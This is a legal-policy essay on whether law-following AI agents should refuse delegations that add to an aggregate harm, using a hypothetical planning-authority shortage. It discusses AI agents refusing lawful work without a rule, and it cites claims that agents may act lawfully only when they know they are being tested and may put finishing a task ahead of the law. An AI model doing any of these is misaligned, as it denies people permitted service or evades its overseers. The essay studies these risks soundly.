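Once the authorities had hired people to do this work, the shortage would end without anyone having to give up AI. If only the largest provider adopted the measure, its 375 customers would decide another 75,000 applications by hand, and the state would still be 25,000 short. Some of those customers might also switch to a rival whose agent decided every application.

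An agent that returns the tenth application is following company policy. State law allows the agent to decide all 2,000, and the AI Act lets the provider choose how to reduce the risk, for example by paying to train planners instead. AmerisourceBergen likewise chose its pharmacy limits as a way to meet a federal duty. But federal rules also restricted what the company could do with a single suspicious order, and neither EU law has a comparable rule for a single delegation.

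The answer would change if the Commission required the provider to return every tenth application. The provider would then break the law whenever its agent kept one it should have returned. A law-following AI would have a legal reason to return the application if it follows the laws that bind its provider as well as those that bind its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on agents, which would settle this point, but the AI Act contains no such duties.

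The distinction also affects what the agent should tell the authority. It would be false for the agent to say that the law forbids it to decide the tenth application, since a rival's agent could lawfully do so. An authority that disliked a company policy could complain to the provider or switch to another one. If the restriction came from the Commission, the authority would have to seek a change in the Commission's decision or the law.

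A reasonable objection to leaving such choices to companies is that the state legislature allowed every authority to delegate all its first decisions, and three private firms would in effect withdraw part of that permission. Hacker and colleagues cite a similar constitutional concern about how much political discretion vague systemic-risk rules give away, and to whom. A provider could answer that the EU legislature told it to reduce systemic risks and that it is free to decide what to sell. This answer is fairly convincing for a mild measure such as returning one application in ten, but weaker if the provider refuses to serve an authority at all, because the law behind that refusal does not clearly mention the harm.

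Neither law currently gives a law-following AI a reason to refuse the 751st request. A legislature that copied these laws could keep the duty on providers, who can change all their agents at once, but it should replace the provider's own judgment of acceptable risk with a numerical limit.

| Question | The Digital Services Act | The AI Act's systemic-risk rules | If copied for delegation to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
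| Whom does the rule bind? | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Every provider of AI agents that make first decisions |
| What does it add up? | The effects of one service's design and use on the public | The risks of developing, selling and using such models; it is unclear whether a provider must count rivals' models | The applications that people still decide across the state |
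| At what level does the total become unlawful? | At no fixed level; the provider's measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective | At no fixed level; under the Code, the provider first decides what is acceptable | Below a fixed number, such as 600,000 a year |
| What makes one act count? | No single use of the service counts separately | No single request counts separately | An agent decides an application that its provider must leave to people |
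| What must the contributor then do? | Assess and reduce the risks, and pay for a yearly audit | Evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Return a fixed share of applications, such as one in ten, to human planners |

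## Who may sue over a harm that everyone shares

The European Commission can fine a platform without proving that the platform harmed the Commission. Private people, however, need standing, the right to bring a complaint to court, and they usually get it by showing that they personally were harmed. This is a problem for suits over aggregate harm, which often falls on everyone at once.

### Injury, causation and redress

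The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court derives three requirements from these words and restated them in an April 2026 ruling, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous Supreme Court Affirms Standing to Challenge Subpoena* (2026).

1. The plaintiff has suffered an injury, or soon will. It must be concrete, meaning real, and particularised, meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally.
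2. The defendant's conduct caused the injury.
3. A court order would probably redress it, at least in part.

Suppose a woman swims in a river until a factory starts releasing waste into it. She can sue because the factory caused her loss and an order to stop would let her swim there again. A man in another state who has only read about the river cannot sue, however angry he is.

In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer wanted the government to publish the CIA's spending, because the Constitution requires a regular published account of public money. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that he could not sue because his complaint was a "generalized grievance" that he shared with every other member of the public. The majority conceded that if he could not sue, perhaps nobody could, and took this as a sign that the matter belonged to Congress and the voters.

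*Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) extended this reasoning to a statute that allowed "any person" to sue. The government had decided that federal agencies need not consult wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two members of an environmental group had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened endangered animals, and hoped to return some day. The Court held that this hope was not enough without actual travel plans. It also held that Congress cannot turn everyone's interest in lawful government into a personal right to sue. But the Court was less strict about procedural claims, saying that someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam may sue over a missing environmental study without proving that the study would have stopped the dam.

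### Widely shared or merely abstract

In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a harm that every voter shared, which *Richardson* might have seemed to rule out. The plaintiffs, a group of voters, wanted the commission to treat a lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The Court reasoned that a statute entitled voters to this information and that being denied it was a concrete injury.

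The majority reasoned that the earlier cases had mostly involved harms that were both widely shared and abstract, such as the common concern that officials should obey the law, and that the main problem was that the harms were abstract. If a contaminated medicine poisons a million people, all of them can sue because each has suffered a concrete harm.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) tightened the test for concreteness. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that these people could sue for damages because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. Congress had given all of them a right to sue, but the Court held that a breach of a statute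 is not by itself a concrete injury.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who did not prescribe the abortion drug mifepristone challenged the FDA's decision to make it easier to obtain. The Court unanimously held that they could not sue, because nothing required them to prescribe the drug and their objection to other people's conduct was not an injury. It repeated that plaintiffs who lack standing do not gain it because no one else could sue.

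### Standing rulings of 2025 and 2026

Even a tiny tangible loss can give someone standing to sue. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California's rules on car emissions. The government replied that carmakers would probably keep making electric cars anyway, so winning would not help the producers. The Court thought even one dollar of extra revenue would be enough for standing.

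In January 2026 the Supreme Court went further for candidates. Congressman Mike Bost had challenged an Illinois rule requiring officials to count some postal votes that arrive after election day. According to Law&Crime's *KBJ says even ACB realizes SCOTUS vote-counting decision 'finds no support'*, the majority held that a candidate has a concrete interest in how officials count the votes, even if the rule loses him no votes or money. Justice Barrett would have based his right to sue on the cost of watching the count for two more weeks. The majority answered that, under her approach, a candidate who paid his poll watchers a penny could sue but one with volunteers could not.

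Two Supreme Court rulings in August 2026, by contrast, went against the plaintiffs on standing. Several states had challenged a presidential order on postal voting, and six justices held that the states lacked standing when they sued because they had not yet suffered concrete harm. A few days later, in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the Court let the government continue building a ballroom at the White House. The majority considered a Trust member who thought the design far too large and expected to pass the site about once a month. It held that the Trust probably lacked standing, since offence and distaste are not injuries and expertise in historic architecture does not change that.

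Chief Justice Roberts dissented. In *Lujan*, the Court had accepted that wanting to see an endangered animal is an interest a court can protect, and it is not obvious why wanting to see a graceful building is different. In *The Supreme Court’s Ballroom Non-Decision*, the Lawfare writer Roberts (2026) concludes that the ruling made the doctrine less clear. *Bost* is more encouraging than the ballroom case for a plaintiff who objects to who makes public decisions, but the majority in *Bost* relied on the special position of a candidate.

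### The special-injury rule

Nuisance law has an older restriction. Under section 821C of the second *Restatement of Torts*, a private person can claim damages for a public nuisance only if the harm differed in kind from what other members of the public suffered. A driver who breaks a leg on an obstruction in the highway can claim damages, but the thousands who had to take a longer route cannot.

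New York's highest court applied this rule strictly in *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001). Part of an office tower's wall had collapsed, the city closed the surrounding streets, and a delicatessen lost five weeks of business. The court rejected its claim because every business in the area had suffered the same kind of loss. The rule protects defendants from endless small claims, but its effect is perverse for aggregate harm, because fewer people can sue when the harm is spread more evenly.

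Unlike federal standing doctrine, the special-injury rule can therefore bar a suit over a concrete loss, such as the delicatessen's lost sales, which it could have calculated exactly.

### Who does not need a private injury

A state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf to end a public nuisance, which is why governments brought the opioid cases. Agencies can enforce the statutes that Congress or a state legislature assigns to them. States can sue to protect their own land, money and laws, though the ruling on postal votes shows that they too need a concrete harm to sue in federal court.

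A legislature can also let ordinary citizens enforce a statute. In federal court they must still show an injury, as *Lujan* and *TransUnion* require, but state courts do not have to follow these limits. Since 1970, for example, Michigan has let any person sue to protect its air, water and other natural resources. The state courts' freedom matters for the planning case, which concerns a state's law and its local authorities.

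Outside the United States, the rules on who may sue range from stricter to much more generous. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German clementine importer challenged a customs duty decision addressed to someone else. The European Court of Justice held that the importer could sue only if the decision affected it because of something that distinguished it from everybody else. Importing clementines did not meet that test, because anyone may do it. In *Carvalho* (2021), the same court applied the test to families who wanted stricter EU climate targets. They argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the court held that this did not single them out. EU governments and the main EU institutions can bring such cases without passing the test.

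In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaints of four older women because none had shown that climate change exposed her to a sufficiently intense personal risk. But it let their association of more than 2,000 women sue, because the association existed to protect people against that threat and could genuinely represent them. The association did not have to prove that any one member could have sued on her own. The court limited this rule to climate change, so an association of residents worried about AI could not simply rely on it.

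In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice considered that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate, so even a state that has not suffered special damage may hold another responsible for a breach. To sue on this basis, a state would still need a court with jurisdiction over the other state.

### A drop in the ocean

A defendant whose share is small can argue that its share did not cause the harm and that stopping it would achieve nothing. In standing law these are objections to causation and redress.

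*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the leading American case on this question. Massachusetts and others wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that regulating American cars would make little difference while emissions grew elsewhere. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts could sue, because rising seas were taking coastal land that the state owned. American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which the majority considered a meaningful contribution by any standard. The majority found it enough that regulation would slow the damage, because governments rarely solve a large problem in one step and most regulation would escape review if courts ignored partial steps.

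The Dutch Supreme Court had a harder case in *Urgenda* (2019), since the Netherlands produced only about 0.5 per cent of world emissions. It still upheld an order to cut Dutch emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The world can emit only a limited further amount before warming becomes dangerous, and every reduction leaves more of that amount, so the court concluded that no reduction is negligible. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether measures that Switzerland had failed to take had a real prospect of reducing the harm, rather than applying the but-for test. Montana's highest court, in *Held v. Montana* (2024), likewise refused to let the state excuse its own emissions by pointing to everyone else's. It struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews.

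In each of these cases the judges could start from a duty in a statute, a constitution or a human-rights treaty, and they rejected the argument that making only a small contribution to the harm excused breaching that duty. They did not hold that every small contribution to a large harm is unlawful.

### The American withdrawal of 2026

The argument that failed in *Massachusetts* came up again in February 2026, when the EPA repealed its main finding on greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act requires standards for new-vehicle pollutants that "cause, or contribute to" dangerous air pollution, as quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that the agency must find both that the pollution is dangerous and that the emissions cause or contribute to it.

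In 2009 the EPA had made both findings. It put the vehicles' share of annual world emissions at 4.3 per cent and accepted that it would normally expect a larger share from a contributor to local smog. But it reasoned that contributors to a global problem "must do their part" even if their shares are small, because otherwise each could wait for the others to act.

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three main reasons for the reversal. The agency now thinks that the statute covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress would have had to clearly authorise climate rules. It also considers the rules futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles, old and new, would have a trivial effect. It models this effect as 0.037°C less warming by 2100 and 1.4 centimetres less sea-level rise,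 and compares it with the 0.14°C variability in measured world temperature between 2016 and 2025. Actual standards would have a smaller effect because they apply only to new vehicles, which the agency illustrates by halving the figures to about 0.019°C and 0.7 centimetres.

The comparison with measured variability establishes that the effect would be hard to observe, which is different from its being absent. The Dutch dispute over tiny nitrogen deposits turned on the same distinction. The agency's own model projects 1.28°C of further warming between 2027 and 2100, and

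1.28 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 35.

About 35 sources the size of the American vehicle fleet would therefore account for all of that warming, yet the futility argument implies that none of them would be worth regulating.

The EPA has a better point about cost. It cannot control the other 34 sources, and it claims in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. Congress could sensibly decide that this is too much to spend for so small an effect. But the statute's test for starting to regulate is whether a source contributes to a harm, which is a separate question from whether reducing its contribution is worth the cost. The EPA replies that emissions hardly "contribute" in the legal sense if regulating them cannot help. It also reads *Massachusetts* narrowly, as a ruling that greenhouse gases are air pollutants but not that the agency must find them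 dangerous. The Court's remarks about partial steps come from its discussion of standing, so they don't directly settle what the statute means.

The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 and is being challenged in the D.C. Circuit. Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February, according to CBS News' *Trump administration sued over reversal of key climate finding*. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes a second suit, filed in March and joined by 24 states, ten cities and five counties, and a petition asking the agency to reconsider its claim of futility. On 5 October the court refused a request by a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

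Young plaintiffs have done worse with broader claims. Clark (2026), in *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*, reports that another federal appeals court rejected one such case in August. The trial judge had accepted that climate change was injuring the plaintiffs but thought a court had no power to grant the remedy they wanted.

### Who could sue over diffuse delegation

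Several people in the planning case have lost something, but the clearest losses mostly come from a single delegation, not from the shortage that the delegations together produced.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A resident | The state can no longer run its planning system without AI | A federal judge would probably call this abstract, and under the special-injury rule everyone has suffered it equally |
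| An applicant whose application an AI agent refused | She cannot build | She can challenge that decision, but the other 749 delegations did not cause it |
| A planner who lost his job | Lost wages | His own employer caused the loss, and lawfully |
| An authority that wants to employ planners again | It must pay far more to recruit them | Hundreds of authorities caused the scarcity together |
| The state's attorney general | The state's interest in institutions that its people can run | State law permits every delegation |

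The authority that wants its planners back is the most promising private plaintiff. If each planner now costs it $20,000 a year more than before the shortage, it has a concrete loss caused by the delegations in aggregate. After *Diamond*, even a much smaller loss would be enough. The other authorities would argue that stopping any one of them would change nothing. The reasoning in *Massachusetts* helps the plaintiff answer this, because an order that made some of them train planners again would reduce the scarcity without ending it.

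The loss of capacity that the applicant complains about would weaken her remedy. A court could order that a person reconsider her application, but if her authority no longer employs anyone trained to do so, it might be unable to comply promptly.

A legislature could make residents' suits much easier by copying the disclosure law in *Akins*. If a statute required every authority to publish the number of trained planners it employs, a resident whose authority refused could say that she lacked information the law entitled her to. She would have a stronger case in federal court if she needed the figures for something like deciding how to vote. If she won, she would learn how large the shortage was, but no one would be obliged to reduce it.

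### A duty that nobody can enforce

An act can be unlawful even if nobody can sue over it. The Supreme Court treats whether someone can sue and whether the act is lawful as separate questions. In the ballroom case, the majority wrote that "we do not pass upon the legality of the government's East Wing project". The New Republic's *The Legal Wreckage of the Supreme Court’s Ballroom Follies* quotes this sentence and argues that the building is plainly illegal. In the postal voting case, the justices added that later measures under the order would not necessarily be lawful, according to Scripps News' *What's next after Supreme Court clears path for Trump mail-in ballot order*. California's governor promised to sue again. If the state's injury becomes concrete, a court may rule on a duty that already existed before the state could sue.

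*TransUnion* is the clearest example. The company owed all 8,185 people the same duty of accuracy, and the Court assumed that it had breached that duty to each of them, but only 1,853 could claim damages. A law-following AI preparing the company's files would also have had to keep the false alerts out of the other 6,332 people's files, and federal agencies could still have acted against the company.

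Some lawyers would object that a duty no court will ever enforce looks rather empty, because Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), defined law as predictions of what the courts will do. Even on Holmes's view, the lack of a plaintiff today is poor evidence that no court will ever enforce the duty, because an agency may act, a state may suffer a loss or a legislature may allow more people to sue. How far an AI should rely on such predictions is a question about how it should make decisions.

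A duty that nobody can sue to enforce is harder for an AI to follow, because no judge explains what its unclear provisions mean. *Richardson* left Congress to decide how much detail a "regular Statement and Account" of public money requires. An AI working for a government department would have to interpret those words with little help from the courts, and any mistake might go uncorrected for years.

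Suppose the legislature in the planning case limited delegation to 700 authorities but gave nobody the power to enforce the limit. Since 750 have already delegated, any further delegation would be unlawful, and a law-following AI would have to refuse the 751st authority's request even though no one could sue that authority. If the legislature instead set no limit but let every resident sue over the shortage of planners, a court would hear the residents' case but rule against them because no authority had broken any rule. The AI would still have no legal reason to refuse.

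## How a law-following AI could decide a single request

A cap of 700 delegations would be easy to apply, but legislatures often write vaguer rules. Suppose the statute in the planning case instead barred an authority from delegating its first decisions if doing so "would leave the state without adequate planning capacity". A law-following AI that receives the 751st request could read those words in two ways. It could conclude that the request is lawful because capacity is already inadequate and one more delegation changes nothing, or that it is unlawful because the legislature wanted delegation to stop while planners were scarce.

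### Its own reading or a court's

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways an AI could settle such questions. It could form its own view from the statute and the precedents, or it could predict how a court would rule.

An AI that relies on its own view of the law may reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. A model with an eccentric legal theory would give the same advice to all 375 authorities that use the largest provider, whereas a human lawyer with such a theory misleads only a few clients. Kolt calls uniformity of this kind a "legal monoculture". The law may also sometimes be indeterminate, in which case the AI would have no correct reading to find.

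An AI that predicts how a court would rule defers to people who already have the authority to settle disputes. But some rules rarely reach a court, and a limit on delegation that nobody has standing to enforce would be one of them. An AI that asked only whether a judge would stop the 751st delegation might answer no because nobody has standing to sue, regardless of what the statute forbids.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest part of a solution. When the AI predicts a ruling, it should not count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, because these would change the outcome without making the conduct lawful. The same reasoning applies to standing, so the AI should predict what an honest court would decide if someone brought the case, and ignore the chance that nobody will. A duty that nobody can enforce would then still count, although the AI would have to guess if no court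 had decided a similar case.

A prediction without reasons is also hard to challenge. An authority told only that a court would probably say no cannot tell whether the AI misread the statute or overlooked a fact. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) stress that legal systems depend on explanations as well as predictions. Their *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* summarises discussions among more than forty scholars at Cambridge in August 2025.

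The workshop also left open whether an AI should follow a statute's wording or its purpose. Suppose the legislature caps delegation at 700 authorities, and 52 of the 751 delegating authorities then form a joint board, which delegates once on behalf of all 52. The register now shows 700 delegations, which meets the cap, but no planner has returned to work. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an AI that follows the wording will exploit such gaps, while an AI that follows the purpose must make moral and social judgements. That brings back the disputes about human values that law-following was supposed to avoid.

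Her objection is strong for broad words such as "fair", but weaker for a cap with a stated purpose. A legislature can write that purpose into the statute and forbid arrangements meant to evade the limit, as Congress did for cash deposits. The AI would still have to use judgement, but about one known purpose rather than values in general.

The reasonableness standards in nuisance law create a different problem. The workshop report describes a study in which human jurors and language models, when judging negligence, both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. This habit would be dangerous in cases of aggregate harm. If the precaution is keeping trained planners, which every authority once did and only a quarter do now, the model would find it more reasonable to go without them as more authorities did so.

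### Which laws, and how strictly

A cap on delegation would be an ordinary administrative statute, outside the areas of law to which O'Keefe and colleagues give priority. An AI designed to follow only the law in those areas would therefore accept the 751st request even if the cap forbade it. A legislature that based a rule on one of the doctrines would also have to ensure that AI agents followed it.

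Companies' own documents are an uncertain guide. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's published specification requires its models to comply with applicable laws, but Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not include legal compliance among its "hard constraints". One modest proposal from O'Keefe and colleagues is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so.

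The designers must also decide how much legal risk an agent may take. Suppose a provider's agents go ahead whenever they think an act is less than 5 per cent likely to be unlawful. If they handle 100,000 requests a year that each have a 4 per cent chance of being unlawful, they will break the law about 4,000 times a year, even though each decision seemed reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues still accept some legal risk, partly because some disobedience helps the law to develop. The limit could sensibly depend on how easily people can undo a mistake. Rebuilding a planning department takes years, so an agent with serious doubts about a delegation should wait for an answer.

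Very strict obedience has its own dangers. The workshop report compares it to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law. Legislators may have expected officials to enforce a rule only occasionally. Suppose an old statute requires an officer to visit every site, but planners have always ignored it for garages. Agents that obeyed it strictly could delay thousands of garages that nobody wanted to stop.

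According to the report, an AI could also learn to refuse unfairly. If its training data associated men with violent crime, it might refuse a man's request but accept the same request from a woman, which could violate discrimination law.

Law-following AIs would also give more power to whoever interprets the law. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single trial judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every such AI at once. Even an honest judge's mistake would do far more damage than it does today. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest having a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first.

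### The planning case under each doctrine

Of the state's 1,000 authorities, 750 have already delegated, and the 751st makes up 0.1 per cent of the total. The largest provider serves half of those 750, or 37.5 per cent of all authorities. Under the doctrines as they stand, none of these figures is a reason to refuse, so a law-following AI would comply. If the legislature copied the contributor rule from nuisance law with a cap of 700 delegations, the AI would refuse the 751st request unless the authority met the rule's conditions.

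| Doctrine | Result as it stands | Result if copied for delegation | Who would bear the copied duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Comply: the shortage infringes no recognised public right, and state law permits delegation | Refuse, unless the authority keeps enough trained planners or helps pay to train them | Authority |
| Suspicious drug orders | Comply: the rule covers only controlled drugs | Report and hold the request until the authority shows that it will keep enough planners | Provider |
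| Tied contracts in EU law | Comply: delegating does not restrict anyone's choice of supplier | Refuse or set conditions, if a regulator has found that authorities cannot take decisions back | Provider |
| Structuring of cash deposits | Comply: the rule covers only cash reports | Comply: the authority is not splitting a delegation to avoid a rule | Authority |
| NEPA | Comply: the loss of planners is not an environmental effect | Comply once the authority has published a study | Authority |
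| Habitats Directive | Comply: no protected site is at risk | Refuse, unless the authority keeps its planners or secures an equal gain elsewhere | State, as the approving body |
| New Jersey permits | Comply: an AI agent is not a listed facility | Refuse without a regulator's approval | State |
| Commerce clause | Comply: a power to legislate creates no duty | Comply, for the same reason | State |
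| Wheat law of 1938 | Comply: the law covers only wheat | Decide 1,400 applications a year and leave 600 to people | Authority |
| Section 113 designation | Comply: it covers only financial companies | Comply, while the provider helps its customers prepare to resume decisions | Provider |
| Original British mortgage limit | Comply: it covers only mortgages | Decide up to 70 per cent of the applications | Authority |
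| EU systemic-risk rules | Comply: neither law forbids a single delegation | Accept, but return a fixed share of applications to people | Provider |

Rules copied from the wheat law and the mortgage limit are the easiest for an AI to apply, because they divide the total in advance. If the state must approve each delegation, the AI only has to check for the approval, not assess the shortage itself. Kolt and colleagues likewise argue that law-following agents could reduce systemic risks, but only if the law already targets the conduct that causes them.

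### What one instance knows and what its provider can count

A provider runs many copies, or instances, of the same model. The instance that receives the 751st request has access to that authority's instructions and whatever its tools can find. Without a register, it may be unable to detect that 750 other authorities have delegated.

The provider's billing records show 375 customers, well below 700. The provider could estimate the total from its market share, but a small error in that share could change its conclusion. If it believed that it supplied 55 per cent of the delegating authorities, it would estimate a total of about 682 and conclude that the state still had enough planners. If it believed that its share was 45 per cent, it would estimate about 833. The true total is 750, so an honest provider could estimate too low or too high.

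*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends collecting such information for the whole system. It describes a "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is hard to trace when large numbers of agents interact. It proposes tamper-proof records of agents' actions, identities that link each agent to a legal owner, and continuous monitoring of systemic risks. It focuses mainly on agents that work together or trade with one another, but a register of delegations would apply the same idea to agents that never interact.

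Knowing the total can create a legal duty to refuse only where a rule makes knowledge relevant, as nuisance law sometimes does. In the planning case, the statute permits the delegation regardless of what the authority, the agent or the provider knows.

An agent's knowledge affects what it should tell its principal. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask the principal to clarify an instruction. Human agents must also generally pass on facts that the principal would want to know, unless this would breach a duty to someone else. AI systems are not legal agents today, but designers can build these duties into them. An authority about to dismiss its planners would surely want to know that it may be unable to replace them.

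Some workshop participants wanted to go further and give AI systems duties of loyalty to a wider group, perhaps including the general public. An agent with such a duty would have to weigh the shortage against its principal's wishes. But the public doesn't give a single set of instructions, so the agent would have to decide for itself how much human planning the public wants.

If duties depended only on knowledge, AI providers would also have a reason not to look. A company could avoid the duties by deleting its counts or keeping them from its models. A legislature could prevent this by requiring providers to keep counts, much as federal rules require drug distributors to look for suspicious orders.

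### Five responses, from compliance to refusal

The simplest response is to comply without comment. This respects the legislature's permission, treats the 751st authority like the 750 before it, and requires no opinion from the agent about how many planners the state should have. But 750 agents could each have correctly reasoned this way, and the shortage would still have followed.

An agent can also comply while warning the authority about the cumulative effect. It might say that 750 of the 1,000 authorities have delegated, and that the state no longer has enough planners to manage without AI. This takes almost no effort and leaves the decision with the authority. The warning would have been more useful when 690 had delegated, because each authority that held back could still have helped prevent the shortage. The 751st may conclude that its own choice no longer matters. The agent also needs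 a reliable figure, and people tend to ignore a warning they see with every request.

Asking the accountable body to confirm the request is stronger, because the agent waits for an answer. If a planning officer wants to delegate all of an authority's first decisions, the agent could ask whether the elected council has approved. A month's delay is short compared with the years it takes to train a planner, and residents would know whom to hold responsible. But each council answers only to its own residents, so all 751 could knowingly approve their own delegations without anyone having approved the resulting shortage of planners. Only the state legislature can make that choice, and an agent cannot consult it about every request.

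Reporting counts to a regulator informs someone who may be able to act on the total. The provider should do the reporting, and it can give numbers without naming its customers. An instance that secretly reported its own principal for a lawful request would betray the principal's trust and have no violation to report. All the providers must take part, though. If the smallest one did not report, the regulator would learn of only 600 delegations and think that the state was safely below 700. The regulator might also have no power to respond. A scheme for reporting illegal conduct by AI, such as the one Kolt and colleagues recommend, would not detect the problem, because every delegation is lawful.

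Refusing is the only response that directly keeps the agent from adding to the total. If a statute or a regulator's order forbids the delegation, a law-following AI must refuse, and it should explain which rule applies and how the authority could comply. If the AI refuses without such a rule, the authority can go to another provider. Even if all three providers refused, the state would still have 750 delegations and too few planners.

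As the law stands, the agent should comply with the 751st request and tell the authority about the shortage. If the officer's power to make the request is unclear, the agent should also ask the council to confirm it. The provider should report its total to the state if its contracts allow it. Under the vaguer statute about "adequate planning capacity", the agent should hold the request until a court or an authorised official explains what those words mean.

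### Objections to refusing because of the total

Critics could say that an AI that refuses a lawful delegation is making law. Kolt and colleagues warn that even letting AI systems choose which existing laws to follow could undermine equal treatment and eventually the rule of law. An AI that invented a limit of 700 would go further than that, since no legislature had voted for a limit. Supporters of refusal could reply that law is only a minimum standard and that a company may decline lawful business. That reply defends a company policy, but it doesn't show that the agent is obeying the law when it refuses. A clear statutory cap answers most of the critics' objection, because the agent then only applies a limit the legislature chose.

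Latecomers could also complain of unequal treatment, as they can under New Jersey's permit rule. A legislature can reduce this unfairness with equal allowances or expiring approvals. An AI acting alone can offer neither, which is a good reason for it to only give warnings. It can at least give existing customers the same warning when they renew their contracts.

An AI that refused would also ignore the benefits of delegation. Suppose that each delegation saves an authority $400,000 a year, and that the state values the loss of its planning capacity at $500 million. The first 700 delegations save $280 million a year without causing the shortage. The last 50 add only $20 million a year, so they would take 25 years to repay the loss. The shortage looks worthwhile only when all 750 delegations are counted together, because their combined savings of $300 million a year would repay the loss in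 20 months.

These figures support a cap at 700, but not refusing the 751st request on its own, because that delegation would save another $400,000 a year and the shortage already exists. An agent that knew only the total would miss this difference. A legislature can compare the figures before it sets a limit, and it could also charge for delegation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for the costs their actions impose on others. A charge would let an authority with unusually large savings go ahead while discouraging those with little to gain.

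The most serious objection is that mass refusal would itself give providers power. If the largest provider withdrew its agents, 375 authorities would have 750,000 applications a year and few people trained to decide them. Even a threat to withdraw could force those authorities to accept higher prices or new terms. Kolt warns that developers could serve their own businesses by directing their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others. A provider could likewise cite the shortage to refuse an unprofitable customer, then ignore it when a profitable one applied.

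Compliance also gives providers power, because every new customer becomes dependent on them. But refusals need firmer limits, because they let a company decide who may have the service. A statute could allow refusals on aggregate grounds only under a published rule, require a written reason, and let the authority appeal to a body outside the company. It could also bar providers from cutting off existing customers without giving them enough time to rehire planners.

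If every AI refused to breach a limit, a bad limit might even become harder to change. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement by AI would obstruct people who want to challenge a law. An authority that thinks the cap is unlawful should therefore be able to ask a court for a ruling without first making a delegation that breaches it.

### Tests of models' legal compliance

Benchmarks suggest that developers cannot assume that AI agents will obey the law, even when it is clear. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless, realistic requests in 600 categories across six areas of law and checked whether their actions would break EU law. Supplying the text of the relevant regulation helped but did not guarantee compliance. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of obeying copyright law.

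*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduced MAC-Bench, a benchmark for situations in which success and compliance conflict. It creates tasks from legal texts such as the EU's data protection regulation and examines each step an agent takes, because an agent can commit a violation along the way and still produce an acceptable final result. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tested legal judgement by comparing models' and legal experts' assessments of whether AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. It found both promise and limitations.

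The workshop report notes that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. But a model can understand a rule and still break it, so legal knowledge alone is weak evidence that it will obey the law. Hernandez Delgado adds that an agent may behave lawfully only while it recognises that it is being tested, so she recommends continued monitoring after release.

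These four benchmarks test whether an agent follows rules about its own conduct, or whether a model can assess one system's compliance. Good results would therefore be little evidence of how well a model reasons about cumulative effects. A test for the planning case could give an agent the same request under different conditions. If a statute caps delegation at 700, the agent should accept when the register shows 699 and refuse when it shows 700. If there is no statute, it should accept even when the register shows 750, and mention the shortage. If the statute applies but the agent has no access to the register, it should ask for the current total before deciding.
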